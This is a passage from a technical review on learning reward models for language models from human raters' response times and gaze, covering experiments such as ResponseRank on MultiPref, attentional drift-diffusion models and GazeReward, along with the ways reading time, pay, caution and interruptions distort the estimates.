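Kaufmann and colleagues also trained a regression that uses the actual number of seconds, which ResponseRank ignores. It converts each time into a reward difference through a fixed formula, the same one that generated the times in the exact and random versions. When all the groups were equally fast, the regression reached a PDC of 0.70 in the exact version and 0.69 in the random version, against 0.66 for ResponseRank in both. With drift-diffusion times, where the formula was wrong, it reached 0.50, no better than Bradley–Terry, while ResponseRank reached 0.56. When speeds varied between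 groups, the regression's PDC fell to between 0.23 and 0.37. Ignoring the seconds therefore lowered the PDC only slightly when the formula was right and raised it considerably when the formula was wrong.

Unlike most experiments in earlier sections, these simulations test the method against several models of the rater. But in all three versions, stronger preferences produce faster answers on average within each group, and the method received the correct groups. No simulated rater took longer over some pairs for reasons unrelated to preference, such as a longer text.

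Kaufmann and colleagues also tested whether learning reward differences more accurately leads to better behaviour after training. They used three simulated walking and swimming robots and a driving task, and took the strength of each preference directly from the true reward instead of from response times. Systems trained with ResponseRank earned a higher final reward in three of the four tasks, but with only five runs per task, most differences were within the margin of error.

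### Recorded times in MultiPref

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on human response times from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, each judged by four of 227 crowdworkers. To imitate an ordinary dataset, they drew one of the four judgments at random for each training pair. They fitted reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, and repeated the training 30 times. They grouped the comparisons by rater and by eight ranges of text length, then ranked those in each group by response time, two at a time, to limit the effect of noise.

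The table gives scores on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models that uses data from outside MultiPref:

| Source of the ranking | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Recorded response times | 47.2 |
| Strength stated by the rater | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6 |

Recorded times lowered the score by 5.4 points, about as much as a random order did. On new comparisons from MultiPref itself, recorded times raised accuracy from 70.9% to 72.4%, but random rankings raised it to 72.2%. The gain came from the ranking loss, which reduces overfitting, and not from the times. Stopping the Bradley–Terry training one round earlier raised accuracy more, to 74.2%.

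The ranking method accounts for part of the 3.0-point gain from agreement. When the researchers used the same agreement scores as target probabilities in the Bradley–Terry loss, the gain was only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. With agreement, ResponseRank also matched the final Bradley–Terry score using about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair needed four judgments, so it used about 2.8 times as many judgments in total.

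This result shows that the method can use a good signal on real text, so the fault probably lies with the recorded times. The signal doesn't have to be perfect. When the researchers shuffled half of the agreement scores, the version with full-sized groups fell below Bradley–Terry, but the version with groups of two was much more robust.

### Extra questions or long texts

Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the cause is the extra questions, which the recorded times include. Besides picking an answer, the crowdworkers rated helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, marked how strong their preference was and gave justifications. If these tasks had added the same time to every pair a rater judged, they would not have affected the ranking. But the added time probably varied a good deal, and that variation could easily hide a few seconds of hesitation.

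The other possibility is that response time is a weak signal for long texts under any procedure, because most of it goes on reading. An appendix to the paper has some evidence on this. It uses agreement among raters as a substitute for the unknown strength of preference and reports these correlations:

| Quantities compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Time and text length, within each rater | +0.47 |
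| Time and agreement, all raters together | −0.05 |
| Time and agreement, within each rater | −0.08 |
| Time and agreement, within each rater and length range | −0.05 |
| Text length and agreement, within each rater | −0.07 |

Faster answers go with more agreement, as the theory predicts, but the link is tiny. A correlation of −0.08 means roughly that, of two answers by the same rater, the faster one has more agreement behind it 53% of the time instead of 50%. Much of this link is due to text length, since longer texts take longer to judge and also produce slightly less agreement. Grouping answers by length, the obvious way to make times comparable, therefore removed part of the little information the times contained. Changing the number of length ranges, or dropping the grouping, made almost no difference to the results.

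These figures fit the second explanation well, but the first predicts about the same pattern, because time spent on extra questions would weaken the link between response time and agreement without removing the link with length. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of one person's strength of preference. A rater with strong but unusual tastes would answer quickly on pairs where the others disagree, which would hide a real link between time and strength. A more direct check would compare each rater's times with the strength that the same rater stated, which MultiPref also records. The poor RewardBench 2 score doesn't depend on agreement, however, so the times were of little use for training whatever the reason.

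To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a dataset of long answers in which raters make a single choice and the interface records when they make it, before any further questions. De Langis and colleagues found that longer reading times go with lower agreement, which suggests that cleaner records might contain more information, unless text length also explains that link. In later work, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* used response times from choices between foods, where reading is not an issue, and Chang and colleagues' result on chatbot conversations doesn't show whether the total time alone would have been enough.

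## Gaze as a record of how a choice was made

A response time measures how long a choice took, but not which option the rater was looking at during that time. Eye-trackers can record this, and psychologists have extended the drift-diffusion model to use it. Several groups have also added gaze to reward models for language models, but mostly gaze that a program predicted from the text.

### Drift that follows the eyes

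People choosing between two snacks usually look back and forth before they decide. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, proposed that the evidence moves towards the snack the person is looking at, because the other one temporarily counts for less. In their attentional drift-diffusion model, the drift at any moment is

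$$v = \begin{cases} d\,(r_A - \theta\, r_B) & \text{while looking at A} \\ d\,(\theta\, r_A - r_B) & \text{while looking at B} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the values of the two options, $d$ converts value into drift, and $\theta$, between 0 and 1, is the discount on the option out of view. With $\theta = 1$, gaze makes no difference and the ordinary model returns. (The original paper prints the second line with the opposite sign, which would push the evidence towards the wrong boundary.)

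Suppose a person rates snack A at 5 and snack B at 6, and $\theta$ is 0.3. While the person looks at A, the bracket is 5 − 1.8 = 3.2, which favours A. While the person looks at B, it is 1.5 − 6 = −4.5, which favours B. The table uses the paper's estimates of speed and noise, and assumes that the eyes switch often enough that only the share of time spent looking at each snack matters.

| Share of time looking at A | Average of the bracket | Probability of picking A | Mean decision time |
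|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −2.19 | 10% | 1.8 s |
| 50% | −0.65 | 34% | 2.4 s |
| 70% | 0.89 | 71% | 2.3 s |

The ratings are the same in every row, but A becomes the more likely choice once it gets more than 58% of the looking time. The more likely choice differs between the last two rows, but their mean response times are less than a tenth of a second apart, so response times would not reveal what had changed.

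If $g$ is the share of time spent on A, the average drift splits into two parts:

$$\frac{v}{d} = \frac{1+\theta}{2}\,(r_A - r_B) + \frac{1-\theta}{2}\,(2g-1)\,(r_A + r_B)$$

The first part is an ordinary preference. The second is the effect of gaze, which grows with the sum of the two values. When both options are excellent, the evidence moves strongly back and forth as gaze shifts, so it reaches a boundary sooner. This would explain the unexpectedly fast choices between high-value options that Berlinghieri and colleagues found. The second part changes sign when both values are negative. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* cites experiments that found this reversal, with people choosing disliked items less often the longer they looked at them.

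Because this formula uses the sum, adding 10 to every reward would make gaze much more influential, though it changes nothing in the Bradley–Terry model. A developer who wanted to correct for gaze with the formula would therefore have to estimate where zero lies on the reward scale, which can't be done from comparison labels.

### The snack experiment

Krajbich and colleagues tested the model on 39 students who had agreed not to eat for three hours. The students rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10, and then each made 100 choices between snacks they had rated zero or higher. An eye tracker recorded their gaze 50 times a second. Afterwards, each student ate the snack they had chosen in one randomly drawn trial.

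The researchers estimated $\theta$ at 0.3 when they pooled all the students and fitted half of the choices. Models with $\theta$ fixed at 1 or at 0 fitted significantly worse (p = 0.008 and 0.0005). Fitting each student separately gave a higher average, 0.52, and 35 of the 39 estimates were below 1. If $\theta$ were 0.52 and nothing else changed, the 71% in the table would fall to 57%, so the size of the effect is uncertain even within this experiment.

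The pooled fit used choices and response times, but it drew the length of each look at random from the data instead of using the gaze recorded for that choice. The other half of the choices gives a better test. As the model predicted, students tended to pick the snack they had looked at last, unless it was much worse. When they had looked at one snack longer, they also picked it more often than its rating would suggest. Students looked left first 74% of the time, and their first look was no more likely to land on the better snack than on the worse one. Those who looked left first more often also chose the left-hand snack more often (correlation 0.38).

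Showing each option on a random side removes the average advantage of the left. But the drift still varies between showings, which makes the ratio of mean choice to mean time too close to zero, because slower answers weigh more in it. Randomising sides doesn't help if the option itself attracts the eye. Krajbich and colleagues note that visually striking features could sway choices without adding value. If headings or bold text did this in a chatbot's answer, a reward model would learn to assign value to the formatting.

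### Whether gaze causes the choice or follows it

The 2010 paper says that its evidence can't establish that looking at a snack causes people to choose it. *Behavioral Signatures of Post-Decisional Attention in Preferential Choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026) tests two further predictions of the attentional model. First, the last look should predict the choice better when both snacks are highly rated. Second, people who pick the lower-rated snack should have looked at it for especially long, since gaze must have contributed to the choice. Neither prediction held in the original data, and the second also failed in six other sets of food choices.

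They propose that some of the link between gaze and choice arises after the decision. In their alternative model, gaze does not influence the choice, but once people have decided, they look at the chosen snack before pressing the key. This alone reproduces the tendency to choose the snack one looked at last. The model also fits the finding that people looked at the chosen snack even more after pressing the key, when gaze could no longer affect the answer.

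The alternative model can't explain everything either. When people looked at the snacks only two or three times, they were still more likely to choose the first snack they looked at if that first look was longer, which a late eye movement can't account for. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* reports brain-imaging evidence that gaze amplifies the signals of accumulating value. Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that gaze probably both shapes the decision and follows it, although a model combining the two effects failed their second test.

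Experiments that steer people's gaze suggest that gaze has only a small causal effect on choice. Zylberberg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which steering gaze typically moved choices by 2 to 4 percentage points from an even split. With $\theta$ at 0.3, the formula above predicts a larger shift of 17 points, from 50% to 67%, when one of two snacks rated 5 gets 60% of the gaze instead of 50%. The comparison is rough because the experiments differ in how far they shift gaze.

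If gaze causes choices, it distorts them, so a developer should subtract its effect to recover the reward. But if gaze follows preference, subtracting its effect would remove part of what the developer wants to learn. If the eyes move only after the decision, late gaze adds little to the choice the interface already records.

The meaning of gaze also depends on the question people are asked. They look more at the better option when choosing one, but more at the worse option when rejecting one. *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* proposes that attention amplifies the evidence relevant to the task. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that people may simply look at the option they are about to select.

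### Reward models with predicted gaze

Research on language models has mostly not used the attentional model. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, introduced GazeReward, which gives a reward model estimates of how people would read each answer. The estimates come from an existing model trained on eye-tracking data from people reading other texts, not from new eye recordings. It predicts measures such as the total time a reader would spend on each word. A small network converts these predictions into a form the reward model can take in alongside the text, and training uses the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

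*Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changes one step by spreading each predicted reading time over neighbouring tokens, which are words or parts of words, because readers take in some text on either side of the word they are looking at. Training sets how far the spread extends to the left and right. The table gives the accuracy of reward models built on Llama 3 8B, for the version that places the predicted reading times in front of the text. The first two columns come from the GazeReward paper and the last two from Lee and colleagues.

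| Dataset | No gaze | Predicted gaze | Predicted gaze, rerun | Predicted gaze, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | 65.5% | 69.3% | 69.2% | 74.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 53.3% | 59.1% | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| UltraFeedback | – | – | 65.7% | 74.2% |

These gains are large for reward models. The first also appeared with the other two base models that Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tried, although the test sets had only 416 and 364 pairs. On RewardBench, an outside benchmark, predicted gaze raised a Mistral model's accuracy from 41.2% to 60.5%. This is their most striking result, but it is weaker than it looks because the model started below the 50% that guessing would achieve.

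The gains probably have little to do with how raters decide. The gaze predictions depend only on the text, so two raters who chose opposite answers would get identical gaze features. The largest gain in the table, 8.5 points, is on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI model rather than human readers. The features probably help in a more general way, for instance by marking which words carry content. The baseline without gaze also lacks the extra network, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the gaze predictions from that of adding trainable parts. Kaufmann and colleagues' test with random rankings shows why a control for the added parts matters.

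Lee and colleagues' own checks also suggest this. Human readers take in more text to the right of the current word than to the left, and on OASST1 the trained spread usually had this shape. But a symmetric spread reached 74.2%, close to the asymmetric spread's 74.8%, and on HelpSteer2 the trained spread leaned to the left. Spreading the times also reduced the standard deviation over six runs on OASST1 from 4.9 points to 1.3, so part of the higher average may come from fewer bad runs.

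Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, also used predicted gaze, both in the reward model and in the later training of the language model. RLHF normally gives one reward for a whole answer, and they used gaze to distribute it over the answer's tokens. Training converged faster, which saves computation, and the final performance was the same or slightly better. The faster convergence doesn't require gaze to reveal anything about preferences. *AlEYEgnment* (2025) used recorded gaze as well as synthetic gaze, but for judging whether sentences are grammatically acceptable.

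### Gaze recorded from people reading answers

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (*OASST-ETC Dataset*, 2025) tracked the eye movements of 24 people as they judged pairs of answers from OASST1. They spent longer per word on the answers they rejected. The effect was small. The standardised difference was 0.20, which implies that the rejected answer got more time per word in roughly 58% of pairs.

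"Rejected" here comes from the original OASST1 labels, not from the choices of the readers whose eyes were tracked. The result therefore shows that worse answers take slightly longer to read per word, perhaps because they are less clear, but not that a reader's gaze reveals that reader's preference. Each answer also appeared on its own screen, so readers could not look back and forth between the two as they do in the attentional model.

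This finding can be consistent with Chang and colleagues' random forest, described earlier, which relied on people reading more of an answer they like. The preferred answers in OASST-ETC were longer, and a reader can spend more time on an answer in total but less on each word. A developer would have to choose between total time and time per word, because the two measures could identify different answers as preferred.

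The same study used one of GazeReward's two gaze predictors to predict reading times for the same texts. For pairs on which all three readers agreed, the recorded reading times differed significantly between preferred and rejected answers, but the predicted times did not (p = 0.31). The predictor therefore misses much of the weak preference signal in real gaze, which is another reason to think that GazeReward's gains come from something else.

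### Checking attention, and what it costs

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* suggests, as future work, using eye-tracking to monitor attention and discard unreliable response times, since crowdworkers' focus varies. The snack experiment used a mild filter of this kind, dropping choices in which the tracker recorded no proper look at either snack at the start or the end. This removed about 3 in 100 choices per student.

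A stricter filter that discards every answer for which the rater barely looked at one option would remove careless clicks, but it would also remove strong preferences, where one glance was enough to rule an option out. Response times are most informative for those preferences. Subtracting the time a rater spent looking away from the screen seems safer, because it keeps the answer and corrects only the response time.

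Either use requires equipment that most raters don't have. OASST-ETC used a desktop tracker in a laboratory, calibrated it for each person, and corrected gaze positions that were recorded on the wrong line of text. It still had to replace two of its 26 participants because of poor data, even though the answers averaged only 58 words. Chang and colleagues' webcams and de Langis and colleagues' mouse tracking are cheaper and work online, but webcams give only a rough estimate of gaze, and uncovering text with a mouse changes how people read.

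Recorded gaze is also unavailable when a reward model scores outputs that nobody has read, so GazeReward predicts gaze for every text. Response times do not have this problem because they are used only in the training loss, and recorded gaze could be used in the same way.

Privacy is harder to protect with gaze data than with response times. De Langis and colleagues warn that even mouse movements could reveal who a participant is, and webcam tracking points a camera at the rater. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues point out that synthetic gaze avoids this concern, but it does so because it contains no information about the individual rater.

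## What response times measure besides preference

Without an eye-tracker, a developer records only one time for each comparison, from the display of the options to the click. It includes the time the rater spends reading, weighing the options and moving the mouse, and may include interruptions such as a phone call. The estimators in earlier sections need the weighing time alone, so including any other time changes the inferred reward.

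The label itself may also be an unreliable measure of preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) places raters' answers on a spectrum from stable preferences, through weak, context-dependent ones, to no preference at all. The field does not yet have tools for telling where an answer falls on this spectrum. Response times might help, but only if developers could tell a rater who is torn from one who is still reading.

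### How far each disturbance moves the estimate

The table shows how five disturbances change the estimates of a mild preference ($v = 0.5$) and a strong one ($v = 2$). The estimates are based on unlimited answers about one pair, and the developer assumes that the boundary is 1 and that all recorded time is decision time. "Choices" is the estimate based only on how often each option is picked, and "ratio" is the mean choice divided by the mean time.

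| What happens | Mild: choices | Mild: ratio | Strong: choices | Strong: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Reading and clicking add 0.5 s | 0.50 | 0.32 | 2.00 | 0.98 |
| Reading and clicking add 3 s | 0.50 | 0.12 | 2.00 | 0.28 |
| The rater's boundary is 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 answer in 10 is a random click after 0.1 s | 0.44 | 0.49 | 1.32 | 1.95 |
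| 1 answer in 100 includes a one-minute interruption | 0.50 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.89 |

### Reading and clicking

Half a second of reading and clicking lowers the estimated strength of the mild preference by about a third and that of the strong one by half. If the delay depends on the text, it also distorts comparisons between texts. Suppose two answers are both much better than the same reference answer, with a drift of 2, but one adds half a second of reading and the other adds three. The short answer gets a reward of 0.98 and the long one 0.28, so a system trained on these rewards would learn to favour short answers. Two equally bad answers would get −0.98 and −0.28, making the long one seem less bad than it is. In both cases, the delay moves the long answer's estimated reward closer to that of the text it was compared with. Most people read only about a dozen words in three seconds, so the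 effect on real chatbot answers could be much larger.

A delay that varies with the text can change the order of the ratios, and the two published results suggesting that the delay hardly matters don't cover this case. In the table, a strong preference between long texts (0.28) has a lower ratio than a mild preference between short ones (0.32). In the simulations in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, the learner found a rater's favourite about as often when it ignored the delay as when it didn't, but each simulated rater had a single delay for all questions, which can't change the order. Sawarni and colleagues claim that their loss is barely sensitive to a wrong delay, but an earlier section showed that this is mistaken, and here their loss gives the same 0.98 as the plain ratio.

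Subtracting an estimated reading time from the response time is hard to do accurately. De Langis and colleagues found that annotators tend to skip the later parts of responses, so an estimate based on word count would be too high. Annotators were also more likely to re-read the response they chose than the one they rejected, perhaps to confirm a choice they had already made. The simple drift-diffusion model does not account for this re-reading, because it assumes that people finish reading before they start deciding and answer as soon as they have decided.

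New concepts can slow readers down, as can added length. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), people answered questions about explanations of varying complexity. Adding new concepts to an explanation lengthened response times in both subject areas tested. Adding lines lengthened them in only one area, and repeating terms in neither.

In the crowdworker experiments of *Beyond Labels*, by contrast, response time depended on how many words a question contained, and once the analysis accounted for this, the question's difficulty explained no further variation (p = 0.90). The measure of difficulty, the stage of learning at which the algorithm had picked the question, was rough. Still, if hard questions really took no longer than easy ones, we could learn little from these response times about how close the options were.

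### Caution, pay and time pressure

Two raters with the same drift of 1 but boundaries of 1 and 2 appear to have preferences of 1 and 0.5. A Bradley–Terry fit, which uses only choices, errs in the opposite direction. It makes the preference of the more cautious rater, whose boundary is 2, look twice as strong as the other's, because cautious people rarely pick the worse option. The older estimator in which the boundary cancels avoids both errors unless the answers on a pair are unanimous.

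Differences of this size are realistic. Li and colleagues fitted boundaries from 0.715 to 2.467 for the 42 people in the food-gamble data. If the least and most cautious people had equal drifts, the ratio would make the least cautious person's preferences look about 3.5 times as strong.

How raters are paid can shift the boundary for all of them at once. A rater paid per task earns less per hour by thinking longer, so has a reason to decide on less evidence than a rater paid by the hour. Halving the boundary doubles the ratio, so a developer who switched from hourly pay to pay per task might see everyone's estimated preferences grow stronger even though their actual preferences hadn't changed.

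Deadlines also lower the boundary, which gives habits more influence. Chen and Krajbich attribute the more extreme choices people made under a two-second limit to starting points biased towards each person's usual choice. In one of their simulations, the evidence starts 0.25 from the centre, and time pressure cuts the boundary from 1 to 0.5. Under the simple model, an indifferent rater would then pick the usual option 75% of the time instead of 62.5%. The ratio, which should be zero, would rise from 0.27 to 2.7. A hurried rater who habitually picks the longer answer would therefore appear to care strongly about length, and randomising which side each answer appears on would not correct this.

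### Practice, fatigue and attention

People also speed up as they get used to a task. In *The Psychophysics of Human Three-Dimensional Active Visuospatial Problem-Solving* (2023), a laboratory study with three-dimensional objects, the median response time was about 34 seconds on the second to fourth trials and 29 seconds after that. If a rater made the same choices but sped up by the same proportion, the ratio would rise by 17%. Showing pairs in random order turns this bias into noise. The effect of fatigue is harder to predict, because a tired rater might take in evidence more slowly, which looks like a weaker preference, or decide on less evidence, which looks like a stronger one.

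Careless clicking has little effect on the ratio, because random clicks cancel out in the sum of the choices and very fast ones add almost nothing to the total time. The estimate of the strong preference falls from 2 to 1.95, whereas the estimate from choices alone falls to 1.32. Careless clicks do more harm to methods that give extra influence to single fast answers. ResponseRank would put a careless click at the top of its ranking, and the weight $w(t)$ from the section on anonymous raters would make it count for more than a considered answer.

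Interruptions have the opposite effect. If one answer in a hundred is interrupted, the ratio for a strong preference falls by more than half. ResponseRank only puts the interrupted comparison at the bottom of its group, and $w(t)$ gives it almost no weight. Sawarni and colleagues cap each decision time at a large constant, mainly for their proofs, but the cap would also limit the effect of interruptions. With a cap of five seconds, the ratio in the last row of the table would be 1.83 instead of 0.89.

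Researchers usually discard extreme times as well. For the snack data, Li and colleagues followed Clithero and dropped answers that took less than 0.2 seconds or were more than five standard deviations slower than the mean. This removed at most three of each person's 170 answers. But the participants were in a laboratory, and unsupervised raters, such as Wang and Zaman's online workers, may need heavier filtering.

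A minimum response time would also remove strong preferences, like the strict gaze filter in the previous section. Response time is a poor measure of care, too. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017, *Slower is not always better*) gave 391 people the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer, and found that response times were only weakly correlated with accuracy.

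### Hard questions

A rater who compares two programs, one of which has a subtle bug, may spend five minutes finding the bug and then have no doubt about which program is better. Someone who doesn't know the programming language might also take five minutes and then guess. A third rater might take as long on two programs that really are about equally good. Under the drift-diffusion model, all three response times would indicate that the rater was nearly indifferent between the programs because they seemed about equally good, which is true only of the third rater.

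Developers can distinguish some of these cases by collecting labels from several raters. If all the slow raters pick the same program, the question is probably hard but the preference is clear. An even split among them suggests either a close call or guessing. A developer with only one label per pair can't make this distinction.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes two studies, with 57 and 156 participants, in which people judged the same moral scenarios repeatedly. Answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer on average. The researchers found no sign that people had rushed these answers or paid too little attention. They suggest that the scenarios' difficulty contributed, but weak preferences would produce the same pattern.

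People can also choose quickly because a comparison is easy, even when little is at stake. Benkert and colleagues recall an example that Amos Tversky used in 1972 against standard models of choice. Offered a trip to Paris or the same trip plus one dollar, everyone quickly takes the extra dollar. Choosing between Paris and Rome takes longer, and people disagree. The obvious spelling mistake from the first section poses the same problem. Choices and response times both exaggerate its importance, so adding the times can't correct the overestimate and may make the developer more confident in it.

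Benkert and colleagues cite work by Gonçalves showing that people can answer harder questions faster when they notice how complex a problem is before they start on it. For example, a rater who sees two pages of unfamiliar legal text might decide that careful comparison isn't worth the effort and quickly click an answer.

### The critique of reverse inference

Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) argue in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* that things other than intuition also make choices fast, above all a strong preference. They object to a similar inference that psychologists have debated for years. Many had reasoned that fast choices must be intuitive because intuition is fast.

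In Krajbich and colleagues' first experiment, 25 people chose between selfish and generous divisions of money. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, but the difference seems to reflect strength of preference rather than an intuitive tendency to be selfish. The options favoured selfishness, which people chose 64% of the time, and when preferences were equally strong, selfish and generous choices took about the same time (p = 0.38). Choices between money now and money later gave a similar result. When the researchers kept only the questions in which waiting was less attractive, choosing the immediate payment appeared faster, but the difference disappeared once they controlled for strength of preference.

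A third experiment reversed the pattern. An influential earlier study had found that people who decided quickly gave more to a common pot, and concluded that cooperation is intuitive. Krajbich and colleagues repeated the study with 175 people and varied how much each of the four group members received for every unit contributed.

| Return to each member per unit | Average contribution | Faster half | Slower half |
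|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

People who decided quickly gave less when contributing was unattractive and more when it was attractive. The gap in the middle row could be due to chance. A developer who compared the average speed of refusals and helpful answers, for example, would run into the same problem, because the result would depend on which prompts the dataset contained.

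Strength of preference explained the differences in speed in these experiments better than the type of choice did, which supports learning rewards from response times. But inferring a strong preference from a quick answer is also a reverse inference. Suppose that 30% of comparisons involve a strong preference, and that raters answer 80% of those quickly. They also answer 30% of the other comparisons quickly, because some texts are short and some clicks are careless. Then only 53% of the quick answers reflect a strong preference.

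Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), in *Rethinking fast and slow*, reply that the critique applies only to theories that label whole responses as intuitive or deliberate. They defend theories in which people deliberate when two initial responses conflict. In one type of experiment, people read that Paul comes from a group made up almost entirely of nurses, but his description sounds like a doctor's. People who answer "doctor" take about five seconds longer than when the description and the group agree. A less lopsided group, split 700–300 instead of 995–5, shortens this delay but doesn't change the times of people who answer "nurse". Pennycook and colleagues argue that those people spend most of their time overriding the stereotype. They think a simple accumulation model has trouble explaining why the strength of the evidence affects the speed of one answer but not the other.

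Some slow choices in preference data may deserve more weight. A chatbot answer can be fluent, friendly and wrong. A rater who likes it at first and then notices the mistake may choose slowly but strongly prefer the other answer. A method that treats slow choices as weak preferences would give less weight to raters who noticed the mistake than to those who missed it.

The review *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* cites Myrseth and Wollbrant's point that answers can be faster than others in the same experiment and still slow enough to be deliberate. Similarly, when raters take 40 to 60 seconds to compare two long texts, even the fastest raters have plenty of time to check facts, so their speed needn't reflect a strong first reaction.

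### When raters know about the clock

Li and colleagues write that businesses should always obtain consent before recording response times. They are also concerned about privacy, manipulation and bias against people who respond slowly. The formulas produce this bias if a developer ignores each person's delay. In the food-gamble data, fitted delays ranged from 0.2 to 1.9 seconds, so a drift of 1 would appear as 0.79 for the person with the shortest delay and 0.28 for the person with the longest, assuming equal boundaries. People who read in a second language or have difficulty using a mouse would probably have long delays, so their preferences would look weaker than they are.

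Raters who consent to being timed know about it, and some may change their speed to sway the result. Quick clicks count for more under ResponseRank and $w(t)$, but with the ratio, raters in the minority can gain influence by stalling. Suppose nine raters pick A (+1) and one picks B (−1), all in half a second. The choices sum to 8 and the total time is 5 seconds, so the ratio is 1.6. If the rater who picked B waits 30 seconds before clicking, the ratio drops to 0.23. A cap on decision times would limit this effect, as it does for interruptions.

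Most raters probably have no stake in the resulting reward model and care more about being paid. If a platform rejects choices that look too fast, they have a reason to wait until the minimum time has passed, and response times then no longer separate strong preferences from moderate ones. Some raters may paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict. The choice then reflects the chatbot's judgment, and the response time measures copying, pasting and waiting for a reply. The chatbot would probably take longer to process longer texts, so these times could look like ordinary reading times.

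### Recording the parts separately

Developers can avoid some of these problems by changing the interface. One possible design works as follows:

1. Show the prompt alone, and let the rater press a key after reading it.
2. Show the first answer, chosen at random, and wait for another key press.
3. Show the second answer beside the first, with the choice buttons already active.
4. Record when the second answer appears, when the pointer starts to move towards a button, when the rater clicks, and whenever the rater switches to another window.
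5. Ask for ratings and reasons only after the click.

The first two steps measure the rater's reading speed, which the developer can use to estimate how long the second answer takes to read. Recording when the rater switches windows identifies many interruptions and some use of outside tools. Leaving extra questions until the end avoids a likely flaw in MultiPref's recorded times. However, the rater has already formed an opinion of the first answer by the time the second appears, so the evidence may not start at zero. The random order keeps any resulting bias from favouring the same answer every time.

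*Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* shows why separate timestamps help. Forty people gave a first answer to each reasoning problem, rated how right it felt and could then reconsider. The researchers added a delay of about three seconds to half of the trials, so they recorded when people began to respond as well as the total time. When an answer felt right, people had begun to respond slightly sooner (correlation −0.17) and then spent much less time reconsidering (−0.44). If raters can confirm or change a first choice, the time they spend on this second stage might therefore be more informative than the time they take on the first, although confidence in a reasoning answer differs from strength of preference.

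Calibration items can help to separate caution from delay. For an indifferent rater, the simple model gives a mean decision time of $a^2$ and a variance of $2a^4/3$. Suppose a rater's recorded times on evenly matched pairs average 3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.63. The variance is 2.67, so $a^4 = 4$ and $a^2 = 2$. The mean decision time is therefore 2 seconds, the remaining second is delay, and the boundary $a$ is 1.41. Even with 50 recorded times, the estimate of $a^2$ would be uncertain by about a fifth, and a single long interruption could ruin it. Pairs on which earlier raters split evenly are better for calibration than pairs of identical answers, which raters would notice. Some raters will still have a clear preference on the evenly split pairs.

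A simpler method is to compare each rater's times with that rater's own baseline. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* subtracts each person's mean time, and Benkert and colleagues suggest adjusting for the time a person takes on a baseline question. They warn that this fails if two groups answer the baseline equally fast but one finds the main question more confusing. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* reports that people who scored higher on intelligence tests were faster on simple problems but slower on hard ones. A baseline from easy questions would therefore make their preferences on hard ones look too weak.

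A baseline can't fully correct for caution either. Extra caution slows near-ties much more than easy choices (see the section on the drift-diffusion model), so neither subtracting a fixed amount from response times nor dividing them by a fixed amount fully removes its effect.

Timestamps also won't reveal every bias the display introduces. In *Perceptual salience influences food choices independently of health and taste preferences* (Dai, Cone and Moher, 2020), 50 online workers chose between a healthy and an unhealthy food. They picked the healthy one 50% of the time when both pictures were equally bright, 53% when its picture was brighter and 47% when the unhealthy food's picture was brighter. The researchers found no effect of brightness on response times. A developer would have to prevent this kind of bias by showing both answers in the same format.

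## When the assumed model of the rater is wrong

A careful interface can keep some distortions out of the data, but the developer still has to assume how raters' values lead to their clicks. Suppose a rater repeatedly and quickly picks the longer of two answers. The rater may value length, may care only about accuracy and take length as a sign of it, or may have no real view and click on whatever looks more substantial. A drift-diffusion fit gives length the same large reward in all three cases.

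### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. An observer sees only the behaviour, and their first theorem shows that any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

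Scientists usually deal with a surplus of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By this measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they did.
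- The person always picks the worst action and wants to avoid exactly what they did.

Each adds very little to a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation needs much more detail. For example, irrelevant numbers sway how much people will pay for goods, so an explanation would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it is stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The claim that sensible explanations are longer is only a conjecture, and the length of a program depends on the programming language. It is harder to dispute the narrower result that reversing both the reward and the planner in any explanation leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program barely longer. In the reversed explanation, the person pursues what they dislike, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

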